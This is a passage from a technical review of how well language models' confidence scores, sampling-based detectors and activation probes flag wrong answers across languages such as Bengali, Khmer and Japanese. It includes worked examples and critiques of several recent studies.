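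The order of the methods changed when five of the tuned models had to answer without seeing the options. Hedges then had the lower ECE, at 49.0% against 53.7% for token probabilities. The probability of a written answer depends partly on how natural its wording is, so a wrong answer in common words can still receive high probability. Neither method was a good detector, with an AUROC of 0.56 for hedges and 0.55 for token probabilities. Both had Brier scores at least twice that of a constant confidence equal to average accuracy. These results may be too pessimistic because some exam questions make little sense without their options. The comparison didn't include repeated sampling because open answers would have to be grouped by meaning, as in semantic entropy.

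Across all the multiple-choice experiments, English had the lowest average ECE, though its lead over French wasn't statistically significant. Differences in accuracy explained part of the variation in ECE between languages, but language remained associated with calibration error after Terranova and colleagues adjusted for accuracy.

### An English threshold in another language

A system that abstains when its confidence is low needs a threshold, and developers may have only English data for choosing one. The following numbers are invented to illustrate the risk of using that threshold in another language. A model answers 100 questions in English and 100 in Bengali, each with a confidence of either 0.95 or 0.50.

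| Language | Confidence | Answers | Right answers | Confidence after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.95 | 60 | 57 | 0.95 |
| English | 0.50 | 40 | 20 | 0.50 |
| Bengali | 0.95 | 50 | 30 | 0.60 |
| Bengali | 0.50 | 50 | 10 | 0.20 |

The developer sets the threshold at 0.9 because only 3 of the 60 English answers above it (5%) are wrong. Of the 50 Bengali answers that score above the same threshold, 20 (40%) are wrong.

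Du, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence*, measured this effect in 25 "decision models", which return a probability for each option of a fixed question. For each model, they chose the probability threshold above which 95% of answers were right in English, then applied it to the same items in 13 other languages. Accuracy above the threshold was 92.6% on average and 90.0% in Tamil, so answers above the threshold were wrong twice as often in Tamil as in English.

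The threshold failed because confidence fell by only 1.8 points while accuracy fell by 3.5, about twice as much. On knowledge questions in Tamil, accuracy fell by 20 points and overconfidence grew by 8.4, so a threshold for detecting missing knowledge could fail more badly there than it does on average. The test may also understate the problem, because a language model translated 21% of the non-English items. When Du and colleagues compared translations of the same items on two of the tests, the models always scored higher on the language model's translations than on human ones.

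An English threshold can also reject too many correct answers in other languages. In *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage*, Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) sent 1,000 short requests, such as asking for the time, to three commercial decision services in 51 languages. The services had to identify what the user wanted, with a confidence threshold of 0.9. The confidence of OpenAI's gpt-6-luna passed the threshold on 59% of requests in English, 36% in Swahili and 27% in Javanese. Few of the accepted answers were wrong, at most 8.2% in any language and service. But the threshold rejected correct answers to 32% of all Swahili requests, compared with 22% in English.

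On a second test, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, 29% of the Urdu answers that gpt-6-luna's threshold accepted were wrong, the highest rate of any language tested. The same model can therefore be too cautious on one task and too confident on another, and a developer needs labelled questions in the language to tell which. ECE may not reveal the problem. For gpt-6-luna on the short requests, Yao and colleagues found no significant difference in ECE between English and any other language, despite large differences in how many answers passed the threshold.

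### What rescaling can repair

In the invented example, a developer with labelled Bengali questions could replace each confidence score with the share of right answers in its group, 0.60 for the upper group and 0.20 for the lower. This would reduce the Bengali ECE from 33% to zero. The Bengali AUROC would stay at 0.71, because every answer in the upper group would still rank above every answer in the lower one. Any rescaling that preserves the order of the confidence scores leaves the AUROC unchanged.

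Rescaling does change the ranking of all 200 answers together. The 20 wrong Bengali answers that were at 0.95 used to tie with the best English answers and now rank below them. The pooled AUROC rises from 0.73 to 0.82, although the AUROC within each language stays the same. This helps a system that handles several languages together, but a Bengali speaker can't tell any better than before which Bengali answers to trust. The 0.9 threshold now lets through no Bengali answers, although 40 of the 100 are right.

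Rescaling every language's confidence scores by the same function doesn't change the pooled ranking either. Temperature scaling divides the model's raw scores by a constant *T* before converting them to probabilities, so a *T* above 1 lowers confidence and a *T* below 1 raises it. When Zhou and colleagues applied a single temperature to the last layer, Llama's AUROC stayed at 0.64 and its ECE rose slightly, from 22.4% to 23.4%. One value could hardly suit both English, where Llama was well calibrated, and languages where it was underconfident.

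Some common methods don't exactly preserve the order of answers by confidence. Isotonic regression fits a step function, so it gives the same confidence to some answers that previously differed. This may be why Llama's AUROC fell from 0.73 to 0.69 in the last row of the LACE table. Temperature scaling can also reorder a few answers when there are more than two options, because the new confidence depends on how the model divided the remaining probability among the other options.

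Du and colleagues lowered the average ECE of real models from 4.1% to 2.9% by using a separate temperature for each language, fitted to 500 labelled items per language. Using the English temperature everywhere overcorrected and left the models 2.1 points underconfident. Changing the temperature can't remove the difference in AUROC, which was 0.85 in Tamil and 0.90 for the same items in English. A separate threshold for Tamil restored 95% accuracy but accepted only 60% of answers, compared with 85% in English.

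Yao and colleagues also fitted a separate threshold for each language, aiming for a 5% error rate among accepted answers. The share of answers accepted was still 17 to 19 points higher in English than the average for the other languages. Translating the requests into English first reduced this gap to between 7 and 14 points.

### Who gets the larger model

A system can also use a small model's confidence to decide which questions to pass to a larger one. Hossen, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?*, tested this in English, Bengali, Hindi and Urdu with three pairs of open-weight models. The small models had 1 to 1.7 billion parameters and the large ones 3 to 4 billion. They measured confidence by the margin between the probabilities of the two most likely options. The system ranked the questions in all four languages together and sent the half with the smallest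 margins to the larger model.

On reading comprehension and topic classification, this was 1.4 to 5.6 points more accurate than sending a random half. On a test of knowledge and reasoning, it was no better than random for two of the three pairs and only 1.1 points better for the third. The margin had an average AUROC of 0.51 for finding errors that the larger model would correct.

Hossen and colleagues conclude that confidence on the knowledge test was also an unreliable sign of whether the small model was right. That was true of Llama, which got 86% of its most confident fifth of answers wrong, compared with 85% of all its answers. For Qwen3, the figures were 63% and 79%, so its most confident answers were somewhat more likely to be right. Its confidence still didn't identify the questions on which the larger model would help, perhaps because the larger model also got wrong many of the questions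 that Qwen3 answered least confidently.

Ranking questions from all the languages together also sent a different share of each language's questions to the larger model. The widest difference was 30 points, for Qwen3 on reading comprehension, where the larger model received 28% of the English questions and 59% of the Hindi ones. Averaged over all nine combinations of model pair and test, the larger model received 44% of English questions and 51–53% in the other languages. The small models tended to have larger margins in English, so some English errors that the larger model could have corrected were never sent to it.

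The alternative was to rank each language's questions separately and send half of them. The next table gives the average accuracy of both methods.

| Language | Ranked together | Half of each language |
|---|---|---|
| English | 61.1% | 62.5% |
| Bengali | 49.1% | 48.5% |
| Hindi | 51.9% | 51.6% |
| Urdu | 47.9% | 47.6% |

English speakers lost the most accuracy, 1.35 points, although English remained the most accurate language. Speakers of the other languages gained up to 0.6 points, but more of them had to wait for a second, larger model to answer. This pattern didn't hold in all nine combinations, as Bengali had the smallest share of questions sent to the larger model in three of them and Urdu in one. Average accuracy over the four languages was 52.5% with either method, so ranking the languages together shifted accuracy from English to the others without raising the average.

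## Repeated sampling and trained classifiers compared in five languages

Models make more mistakes in Bengali than in English. If detectors also got worse where models make more mistakes, they would be least reliable for the people who most need a warning. Datta and colleagues tested whether this happens with two detectors based on repeated sampling and one trained on the model's internal activations.

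The comparison used four open-weight models, two Mistral models with 7 and 24 billion parameters and two Llama models with 8 and 70 billion. Three of the five tasks were factual, and each repeated one question for thousands of places, asking for the capital, the country or the official language. GPT-4o-mini translated the place names from English into German, Hindi, Bengali and Urdu. The other two tasks were sets of about 2,500 four-option exam questions, one in science and mathematics and one in the humanities, which had no Urdu version.

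### Agreement among sampled answers

Both sampling detectors first have the model answer a question once at temperature zero, which gives the answer to be judged. The model then answers the question 20 more times at temperature 1, which lets the answers vary. It should keep giving the same answer if it has learned the fact, and different ones if it is guessing.

Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *SelfCheckGPT*, proposed five ways of measuring this agreement. Datta and colleagues used the cheapest, which counts words or short sequences of words. With single words, it works like this:

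1. Pool the words of all the sampled answers and the main answer.
2. Give each word a probability equal to its share of the pool.
3. Average the negative logarithm of this probability over the words of the main answer.
4. Convert the average *a* into a score, 1 − e^(−*a*).

Suppose a model gives these ten answers when asked for the capital of Irion County, and its main answer is "Mertzon".

| Sampled answer | Times given | Group by meaning |
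|---|---|---|
| Mertzon | 4 | A |
| The capital is Mertzon | 2 | A |
| Mertzon, Texas | 1 | A |
| San Angelo | 2 | B |
| Sherwood | 1 | C |

With the main answer included, the pool has 20 words, and 8 of them are "Mertzon", so the score is 1 − 8/20, or 0.6. If the main answer had been "Sherwood", the score would have been 0.9. A higher score therefore means less agreement, although Datta and colleagues say it means more. The score also depends on phrasing. If the model had given all seven Mertzon answers as a single word, the score would have been 0.38, though the model would have been no more certain of the fact.

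Semantic entropy avoids this problem by comparing meanings. *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023) introduced the method, and Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, developed it further. It puts answers with the same meaning into one group and computes

SE = −Σ *P*(*C*) ln *P*(*C*)

where *P*(*C*) is the probability of group *C*. In the simplest version, this is the group's share of the answers. The groups in the example have shares of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, so the entropy is 0.80. Treating every wording as a separate answer would give 1.47. Ten answers with one meaning give zero, and ten with different meanings give 2.30. Datta and colleagues used a version that adds up the probabilities the model assigned to the answers in each group.

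Grouping the sampled answers by meaning is the hard part. Farquhar and colleagues had GPT-3.5 judge whether each of two answers implied the other. Datta and colleagues used LaBSE, a model that turns sentences in many languages into vectors, and grouped answers whose vectors had a cosine similarity above 0.75. This takes less computation, but two different Texan towns could have vectors similar enough to be grouped as the same answer. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) found that grouping by vectors matched human grouping about as well as entailment did on most measures, though its clustering rule differed from Datta and colleagues' rule.

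Neither detector can detect an error that the model repeats. If the model gives the wrong answer "Harbor Beach" all 20 times, both classify it as reliable. Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy only to detect what they call confabulations, wrong answers that change with the random seed.

### A classifier trained on activations

The third detector follows Snyder, Moisescu and Zafar (2023), in *On Early Detection of Hallucinations in Factual Question Answering*, who reached an AUROC of about 0.80 in English. It is a probe on the model's last layer:

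1. Ask the model every question and label each answer right or wrong.
2. Record the last layer's activations at the first token of the answer.
3. Train a small neural network, with one layer of 256 units, on 80% of the questions to predict the label.
4. Test it on the other 20%, about 500 questions.

Datta and colleagues trained a separate classifier for every model, task and language. They tried activations from the fully connected part of the layer and from its attention part, and the results were similar. The figures below are for the fully connected part.

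This detector doesn't need 20 extra answers, and it can produce a result before the model finishes its first answer. But it needs access to the model's internals and, as tested here, about 2,000 labelled questions for each task in each language.

### How far accuracy and AUROC fell

The table shows averages over the four models.

| Task | Accuracy, English | Accuracy, Bengali | AUROC, English | AUROC, Bengali |
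|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals | 77% | 28% | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| Country | 78% | 28% | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| Official language | 81% | 31% | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| Science and mathematics exams | 61% | 42% | 0.80 | 0.66 |
| Humanities exams | 66% | 42% | 0.79 | 0.62 |

On the factual tasks, accuracy fell by about 50 points and AUROC by no more than 0.05. The results in Urdu were similar. In German, AUROC on the country questions rose to 0.90, while accuracy fell to 51%. Faulty labels could explain part of that rise, since a classifier can learn to predict the mistakes of a string-matching rule.

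Datta and colleagues express both falls as percentages of the English score. On capitals in Bengali, the model's accuracy fell by 64% and the classifier's AUROC by 6%. This comparison exaggerates the difference, because a detector that guesses at random still has an AUROC of 0.5. Counting only the part above 0.5, the classifier's AUROC fell by 17%, which is still far less than the fall in accuracy.

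On the exams, the same adjustment removes the difference. In the humanities, the models' lead over the 25% expected from guessing shrank from 41 points to 17, a loss of 59%. The classifier's lead over chance shrank from 0.29 to 0.12, also a loss of 59%. In science and mathematics, the models lost 53% of their lead and the classifier lost 47%. The finding that detectors hold up better than models therefore applies only to the factual tasks.

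Lucky guesses may explain much of the exam result. An ideal detector would always identify whether the model has the answer or is guessing, but it couldn't distinguish a lucky guess from an unlucky one, so those pairs count as ties. If the model is right 66% of the time, it has the answer to about 55% of the questions and guesses another 11% correctly, which gives the ideal detector an AUROC of 0.91. At 42% accuracy, almost half of the right answers are lucky guesses, and the AUROC is only 0.77. Even the ideal detector's AUROC would therefore fall by 0.14 in Bengali, compared with 0.17 for the real classifier.

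### A ratio of the two falls

To summarize the comparison, Datta and colleagues define the "task performance to hallucination ratio". For a language *L*, it is

TPHR(*L*) = log<sub>10</sub>( |accuracy in English − accuracy in *L*| / |AUROC in English − AUROC in *L*| )

with both quantities in points out of 100. A value of 0 means that both changed equally, and a value of 1 means that accuracy changed ten times as much as AUROC.

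The ratio uses absolute values, so it can't distinguish a detector that improved from one that got worse. On the country questions, the larger Mistral model lost 28 points of accuracy in German while its detector gained 8 points, which gives a ratio of 0.54. The larger Llama model also lost 28 points in Hindi, but its detector lost 9, which gives a similar ratio of 0.49.

The ratio also becomes unstable when AUROC hardly changes. One of its highest values, 1.71, is for the larger Mistral model on capitals in Bengali, where accuracy fell by 51 points and AUROC rose by 1. When Datta and colleagues repeated this experiment with 20 random splits of the questions, AUROC fell by half a point on average, which would make the ratio 2.0. Without the logarithm, the ratio rises from 51 to about 100 because of a change in AUROC too small to matter.

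The ratio is undefined when AUROC doesn't change, even though no change is the best possible result for a claim of stability. This happened with the larger Llama model on the official-language questions in Bengali. Reporting the two changes side by side, with their margins of error, would be clearer.

### How many right answers the test contains

The smaller Mistral model answered 73% of the country questions correctly in English and 5% in Bengali. That is about 25 right answers in a test split of 500 Bengali questions. AUROC compares right answers with wrong ones, so the small number of right answers limits its precision, however many wrong answers there are.

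In 1982, Hanley and McNeil, in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, showed how to estimate the standard error. For an AUROC of *A*, with *r* right and *w* wrong answers, the formula is

SE² = [*A*(1 − *A*) + (*r* − 1)(*Q*<sub>1</sub> − *A*²) + (*w* − 1)(*Q*<sub>2</sub> − *A*²)] / (*rw*)

where *Q*<sub>1</sub> = *A*/(2 − *A*) and *Q*<sub>2</sub> = 2*A*²/(1 + *A*). With *A* = 0.80, *r* = 25 and *w* = 475:

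- *Q*<sub>1</sub> = 0.667 and *Q*<sub>2</sub> = 0.711
- SE² = (0.16 + 0.64 + 33.71) / 11,875 = 0.0029
- SE = 0.054

A 95% interval would run from about 0.69 to 0.91. The standard error in English, with 365 right answers, is only 0.02.

The results from the repeated splits match the formula. For this model and task, the Bengali AUROC averaged 0.83 with a spread of 0.054, compared with 0.79 and 0.014 in English. Datta and colleagues describe the spread across their experiments as only around 0.02, which is true of most combinations but not of the one with the fewest right answers.

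On a single split, the difference between 0.83 in Bengali and 0.79 in English has a 95% interval from about −0.07 to +0.15, if the errors in the two languages are independent. So the test can't show whether the detector works better or somewhat worse in Bengali, although it is very unlikely to have fallen to chance. The broader claim doesn't depend on this case, because the other three models had AUROCs between 0.78 and 0.85 in Bengali. Their standard errors are smaller, about 0.02, because they got 31–45% of the Bengali country questions right.

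Accepted answers can also be much less reliable in one language than in another, even when the AUROC is stable. Suppose a threshold accepts 80% of the smaller Mistral model's right answers and 30% of its wrong ones in both English and Bengali, which is plausible for a detector with an AUROC of about 0.8. In English, it would accept 292 right answers and about 40 wrong ones, so 88% of the accepted answers would be right. In Bengali, it would accept 20 right answers and about 142 wrong ones, so only 12% would be right.

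Datta and colleagues also tested the sampling detectors with 10, 15 and 20 sampled answers, and state that the standard errors were below 0.01. This is true of most of their semantic entropy results, but some standard errors for SelfCheckGPT are much larger. The largest, 0.25, is for the larger Mistral model on German country questions, where the mean AUROC was 0.62. Three runs with AUROCs of 0.87, 0.87 and 0.13 would produce almost exactly those figures. Since 0.13 is 1 − 0.87, the score was probably reversed in one of the runs. The main results, with 20 samples, don't show the same problem.

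### Which detector does best in Bengali

The next table compares the detectors' AUROC in Bengali, again averaged over the four models. The three classifier columns differ only in the language of the training questions.

| Task | Classifier, trained on Bengali | Classifier, trained on English | Classifier, trained on all languages | Semantic entropy | SelfCheckGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals | 0.74 | 0.53 | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.66 |
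| Country | 0.82 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| Official language | 0.82 | 0.54 | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Science and mathematics exams | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| Humanities exams | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.53 |

The classifier trained on Bengali beat the better of the two sampling methods by 0.06 to 0.16. In the other four languages, a classifier trained on the test language also had the highest average score across the models on every task. Datta and colleagues conclude that a model's internal signals are a more reliable guide than its answers alone.

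Farquhar and colleagues found the reverse in English. Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.79 over 30 combinations of model and task, compared with 0.69 for a classifier trained on the last hidden state. Their classifier was simpler and learned from only 400 questions per dataset, on varied subjects. Datta and colleagues trained on about 2,000 questions per task, and the questions in each factual task differed only in the place name. That makes it much easier for a classifier to learn which questions the model tends to get right.

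Datta and colleagues also chose a weak version of SelfCheckGPT. When Manakul and colleagues compared the variants on biographies written by GPT-3, scores based on average word probabilities had correlations of 0.41 to 0.62 with human ratings of accuracy. Asking a language model whether each sample supported the sentence being checked raised the correlation to 0.78. The exam format also put the sampling methods at a disadvantage. The model had to add a 20-word explanation to its chosen letter, so two samples could pick the same option and still look different because their explanations differed.

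When trained only on English data, the classifier lost its lead on the factual tasks. On capitals and official languages, it was close to chance in Bengali and worse than either sampling method, so a developer without labelled Bengali questions would do better to sample. Training on all five languages restored the AUROC, but only to about the level reached by training on Bengali alone, so the labelled questions in the other languages gave no measurable benefit.

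To explain the poor transfer, Datta and colleagues imagine an internal scale on which wrong answers lie around −5 and right ones around +5 in English, while in Urdu wrong answers lie around +10 and right ones around −10. A classifier trained on either language would be almost perfect in that language and almost always wrong in the other. Such a complete reversal would give an AUROC near zero, but most of the English-trained classifiers scored between 0.5 and 0.7 on the factual tasks, so what they had learned was mostly irrelevant in the other languages rather than reversed. A uniform shift in scores between languages can't be the cause either, because it would leave the AUROC unchanged.

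Transfer was much better on the exams. In German, the English-trained classifier had an AUROC of 0.73 on both sets, only 0.02 below one trained on German. This is probably because exam answers begin with one of the same four letters in every language, whereas answers on the factual tasks begin with part of a word in the query language, and the model prepares that particular word in its last layer. The choice of layer may also partly explain why other studies find better transfer.

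Averaging the activations over the first ten tokens, instead of using only the first, sometimes helped. For the three smaller models, it raised the English-trained classifier's AUROC on Urdu country questions from 0.55 to 0.69 but slightly lowered the Bengali score.

### Is a yes/no decision easier?

Datta and colleagues suggest that detectors stay accurate because their task is simpler than answering the question. To answer, a model has to choose each token from a vocabulary of many thousands, and in Bengali or Urdu the right tokens were less common in its training data. The detector only has to choose between "right" and "wrong".

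Their evidence is the entropy of the two sets of probabilities. On capitals, the entropy of the larger Mistral model's first token rose from 0.33 in English to 1.76 in Urdu. On country questions, the entropy of the classifier trained on that model hardly changed, at 0.30 in English and 0.34 in Urdu. But a classifier can have low entropy and still favor the wrong verdict. Its entropy also has little room to rise, because with only two options it can't exceed 0.69. For the smaller Mistral model on country questions, the classifier's entropy fell from 0.33 in English to 0.09 in Bengali, presumably because 95% of the answers were wrong, which made "wrong" a safe verdict.

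The exams offer a somewhat better test because the model chooses from four letters, which makes answering almost as simple as detecting. If simplicity protects the detector, its advantage over the model should shrink on the exams. The advantage does shrink, but the lucky guesses would produce the same pattern.

The classifier may also have learned to recognize the kind of place in the question rather than the model's uncertainty. This could be enough to score well, because models presumably know the capitals of countries better than those of counties, and the activations at the first token carry information about the place. Ruling this out would require a second classifier given only the text of the question. If it did equally well, there would be no reason to attribute the first classifier's score to the model's internal signals.

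The sampling methods are not trained on labels, so their results are better evidence that models still show usable signs of uncertainty in Bengali. On country questions, semantic entropy's score fell from 0.77 to 0.70, a loss of 26% of its value above chance, while the models lost 64% of their accuracy. The score's loss was 11% on official languages and 48% on capitals. A simple explanation is that a model that doesn't know a fact tends to give a different wrong answer each time. It would then make many more errors in Bengali, but disagreement among its answers would still reveal many of them.

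## Probes on hidden states and their transfer between languages

A developer who wants a detector for Khmer or Bengali may have no labelled questions in either language, but would need them much less if a probe trained on English or French hidden states also worked in other languages. Datta and colleagues found that their probes mostly didn't transfer on short factual questions, but two other groups got probes to transfer fairly well. Xiao and colleagues probed the model's hidden states for each question before it answered, and Kyriakou and colleagues trained a probe to predict whether the model's answers were right.

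### False premises, invented names and false statements

Xiao and colleagues built three datasets:

- **FreshQAParallel** has 1,200 questions in each of eight languages, half of them with a false premise. Annotators reversed the premise of existing questions, for example by replacing Google with OpenAI in "When did Google release ChatGPT?"
- **SeaRefuse** has about 1,200 test questions in each of five languages. Half concern people, places, events or works that GPT-4o invented.
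- **TrueFalseMultiLang** has 6,085 statements in each of eight languages, some true and some false, on six topics.

A question whose answer is zero, such as "How many humans have landed on Mars?", counts as answerable. To create a false premise, the annotator had to add an event that never happened, such as a first manned mission in 2020.

For each layer and language, Xiao and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the hidden state of the last token, then applied it unchanged to the other languages. A classifier that always gave the same answer would be 50% accurate on the first two datasets.

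The probes did best on SeaRefuse, with 93–97% accuracy in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. However, about five-sixths of the test questions come from a part of the dataset in which GPT-4o wrote all the unanswerable questions, while the answerable ones came from existing question sets. A probe could score well there by detecting GPT-4o's style. FreshQAParallel is a better test because paired questions often differ by only a few words.

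### Layers and languages

In the same Qwen model, probes transferred worst at layer 3 and best at layer 19 of 28. In Llama 3.1 8B, transfer peaked in the middle layers. In both models, it got worse again in the final layers. Xiao and colleagues attribute this pattern to the middle layers representing meaning in a form that languages share, which is similar to Zhou and colleagues' explanation of their calibration results.

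Transfer was uneven even at layer 19. Every probe except the Khmer one did worst in Khmer. The English probe, for example, was 89% accurate in English and 79% in Khmer. The Khmer probe did about equally well in every language. Xiao and colleagues conclude that the features that identify false premises in Khmer also exist in the hidden states of high-resource languages, but not the reverse.

Part of the 10-point drop occurs because the task is harder in Khmer, even for a probe trained on Khmer. A fairer measure of the loss from transfer compares an English-trained probe with a Khmer-trained one, both tested in Khmer.

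### Moving hidden states from one language to another

Xiao and colleagues tried two ways of adjusting Khmer hidden states so that an English probe would work on them. Mean shifting adds the difference between the average hidden states in the two languages:

*x*<sub>shifted</sub> = *x* + (*μ*<sub>English</sub> − *μ*<sub>Khmer</sub>)

Suppose a probe classifies each question by a single number. In English, questions with false premises have values around 2 and sound ones around 6, so a cutoff of 4 separates them. In Khmer, the values are 5 and 9, both above the cutoff, so the probe classifies every question as sound. The average value is 4 in English and 7 in Khmer, and subtracting the difference of 3 from the Khmer values makes the cutoff work again.

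In a test with English, Thai and Chinese, mean shifting raised average accuracy from 53% to 76% at layer 4, but accuracy rose only from 86.0% to 86.5% at layer 18. Averages from about 7,000 unrelated questions per language worked nearly as well, so the method doesn't need labels or translations.

With a linear probe, mean shifting adds the same amount to every score, so it corrects the cutoff but leaves the AUROC unchanged. The layer-4 probe must therefore have ranked questions in the other languages fairly well even without the shift, and it transferred better than its 53% accuracy suggested. The 76% accuracy is also a little surprising so early in the model. Some false premises may be recognizable from their wording, such as the extra details that annotators had to add.

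The second method, linear projection, uses the same questions in both languages. Let each row of *X*<sub>English</sub> and *X*<sub>Khmer</sub> be the hidden state of one question. The method finds the matrix *W* that best turns the Khmer rows into the English ones:

*W* = argmin ‖*X*<sub>English</sub> − *X*<sub>Khmer</sub>*W*‖² = *X*<sub>Khmer</sub><sup>+</sup>*X*<sub>English</sub>

Here *X*<sup>+</sup> is the pseudo-inverse, which gives the least-squares solution. A new Khmer question *x* is mapped to *xW*, and the English probe scores it. A few hundred question pairs brought accuracy close to that of a probe trained on the target language. In a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, the best results were 88% in Khmer with a Malay probe and 87% in Lao with a Thai probe. These figures slightly overstate accuracy because they are the best of many combinations of layer and probe.

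Xiao and colleagues call projection "training-free", but for a linear probe it is equivalent to training a new one. If *v* holds the English probe's weights, the score of a Khmer question, leaving out the constant term, is

*xWv* = *x* · *X*<sub>Khmer</sub><sup>+</sup>(*X*<sub>English</sub>*v*)

The part in brackets contains the English probe's scores for the English questions. Multiplying it by the pseudo-inverse fits those scores to the Khmer hidden states by least squares. The result is a Khmer probe trained on translated questions, with the English probe's scores as labels, so its doing almost as well as an ordinary Khmer probe isn't surprising.

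The equivalence may also explain what Xiao and colleagues call "weak-to-strong generalization". A Khmer probe did better on English questions projected into Khmer than on Khmer questions. They suggest that projection removes details specific to English. A simpler explanation is that the Khmer probe and the projection together act as an English probe, and the model separates sound questions from ones with false premises more clearly in English.

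Copying scores from one language to another works here because translation doesn't change whether a question is answerable. A question that assumes Google released ChatGPT is unanswerable in every language. But a model can name the capital of Irion County correctly in English and get it wrong in Bengali. A probe trained on correct English answers and projected onto Bengali in this way would tend to predict whether the model is right in English. That could help a system decide whether to translate a question, but it would be a poor predictor of whether the Bengali answer is wrong.

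### Why answerability is not knowledge

A model can get an answerable question wrong, as with the question about Irion County asked in Bengali. Recognizing a false premise also requires knowledge. A model that had never learned who released ChatGPT would have no basis for rejecting a question about Google releasing it. When the probe correctly flags this question, it probably does so because the model has learned who released ChatGPT.

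An invented name is more like a missing fact, since the model's training data contains nothing about it. A probe trained on such names might also flag obscure real places, but Xiao and colleagues didn't test this, and a model may well recognize a county's name without knowing its capital. The true and false statements come closest to the problem. A system could turn the model's answer into a statement, such as "The capital of Irion County is Harbor Beach", and use the probe to classify it as true or false. This would help only if the probe could identify falsehoods that the model itself produces.

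Xiao and colleagues also tested whether a model answers better when warned that a question might have a false premise. With the warning, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's score on false-premise questions rose from 31% to 42% in English and from 20% to 44% in Vietnamese, but only from 8% to 12% in Khmer and from 1% to 2% in Lao. The model evidently had problems in Khmer and Lao that a warning couldn't solve. The comparison left out questions with true premises, some of which the model might wrongly reject after the warning.

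### A probe trained on right and wrong answers

Kyriakou and colleagues used correctness labels, which are closer to what a user needs to know. Their probe takes the hidden state *h*<sub>*ℓ*</sub> of one token at every layer *ℓ* and computes a confidence score:

- layer weights: *α*<sub>*ℓ*</sub> = exp(*w*<sub>*ℓ*</sub>) / Σ<sub>*k*</sub> exp(*w*<sub>*k*</sub>)
- weighted average: *h̄* = Σ<sub>*ℓ*</sub> *α*<sub>*ℓ*</sub>*h*<sub>*ℓ*</sub>
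- confidence: *p̂* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*v*·*h̄* + *b*))

Training adjusts *w*, *v* and *b* so that *p̂* is high for right answers and low for wrong ones. Averaging across layers is reasonable because each layer adds to the vector from the previous layer instead of replacing it.

In the main experiments, the probe was trained on French and tested on five other languages without further training. One of the two question sets was MKQA, with up to 5,237 questions per language. GPT-4.1 models judged the answers. The table shows the results for Qwen3 8B on MKQA, with the probe applied at the last token of the answer.

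| Test language | Model's accuracy | AUROC, French probe | AUROC, English probe | AUROC, probe trained on test language | ECE, French probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 18% | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.12 |
| Spanish | 18% | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.20 |
| Russian | 13% | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.16 |
| Polish | 16% | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.24 |
| English | 26% | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.22 |
| Japanese | 12% | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.16 |

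The probe trained on French lost almost no discrimination in Spanish, but in Japanese it scored 0.23 lower than a probe trained on Japanese. Across all pairs of training and test languages, discrimination fell roughly with linguistic distance, and probes transferred best between closely related languages with the same script.

This makes sense because the probe learns one direction, *v*, along which right and wrong French answers separate. The more a model's representation of another language differs from its representation of French, the less right and wrong answers in that language separate along *v*.

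Distance between languages explains individual results only loosely, though. The French probe did better in Russian than in Polish or English. In Japanese, the two models gave opposite results. With Qwen3, the French probe scored 0.64 and the English probe 0.78, while with Llama 3.1 8B, the French probe scored 0.77 and the English probe 0.64. The distances are the same for both models, so something about the model must matter too.

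### Why calibration follows a different pattern

Calibration depended less on linguistic distance than on whether the model was about equally accurate in the two languages. A probe learns how often answers are right in its training language, and this affects all its scores. If right and wrong answers look the same in the new language but right ones are rarer, the ranking stays as good while every score is too high. The correction is to add the following amount to *v*·*h̄* + *b*, where *π* is the share of right answers in each language:

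ln(*π*<sub>test</sub> / (1 − *π*<sub>test</sub>)) − ln(*π*<sub>training</sub> / (1 − *π*<sub>training</sub>))

For a probe trained on English and tested in Japanese, Qwen3's accuracies give a correction of about −0.95, which lowers a confidence of 0.50 to 0.28.

Differences in accuracy can't be the only cause of poor calibration, because Llama 3.1 answered similar shares of the questions correctly in French (27%) and Spanish (24%), yet the French probe's ECE rose from 0.11 to 0.54 in Spanish. Its AUROC in Spanish was still a respectable 0.77. A shift between the average hidden states of the two languages could cause this, because it would move every score by the same amount. If so, mean shifting might repair the calibration, but Kyriakou and colleagues didn't try it. They also didn't test the distance and accuracy explanations directly, for example by matching the share of right answers across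 languages.

In French, the AUROC was higher at the last token of the answer (0.82) than at the last token of the question (0.73). But the last token of the question generally gave better calibration in new languages, with an ECE of 0.14 in Spanish compared with 0.20 at the last token of the answer.

A much simpler method, the length-adjusted likelihood that Qwen3 assigned to its own answer, ranked the answers about as well as the French probe and needed no training. Its AUROC was 0.81 in Spanish, 0.79 in Russian and 0.81 in Japanese, but its ECE was between 0.56 and 0.62. The French probe's main advantage on these questions is therefore better calibration rather than better detection of wrong answers.

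### Why Datta and colleagues found larger losses

The table compares the three studies, with only the factual tasks included for Datta and colleagues.

| | Datta and colleagues | Xiao and colleagues | Kyriakou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label | Answer is right | Question is answerable, or statement is true | Answer is right |
| Questions | One wording per task | Varied | Varied |
| Token | First of the answer | Last of the question or statement | Last of the question or answer |
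| Layer | Last | Each one separately | Weighted average of all |
| Classifier | Network with 256 hidden units | Linear | Linear |
| Lowest-resource languages | Bengali, Urdu | Khmer, Lao | None |

The choice of languages can't be the main reason for the disagreement. Datta and colleagues found large losses even in German, where the English-trained classifier scored 0.57 on country questions and the German-trained one scored 0.90. Kyriakou and colleagues' English probe lost only 0.05 in French, but all their languages have plenty of training text, so their results don't show that a correctness probe would transfer to Bengali.

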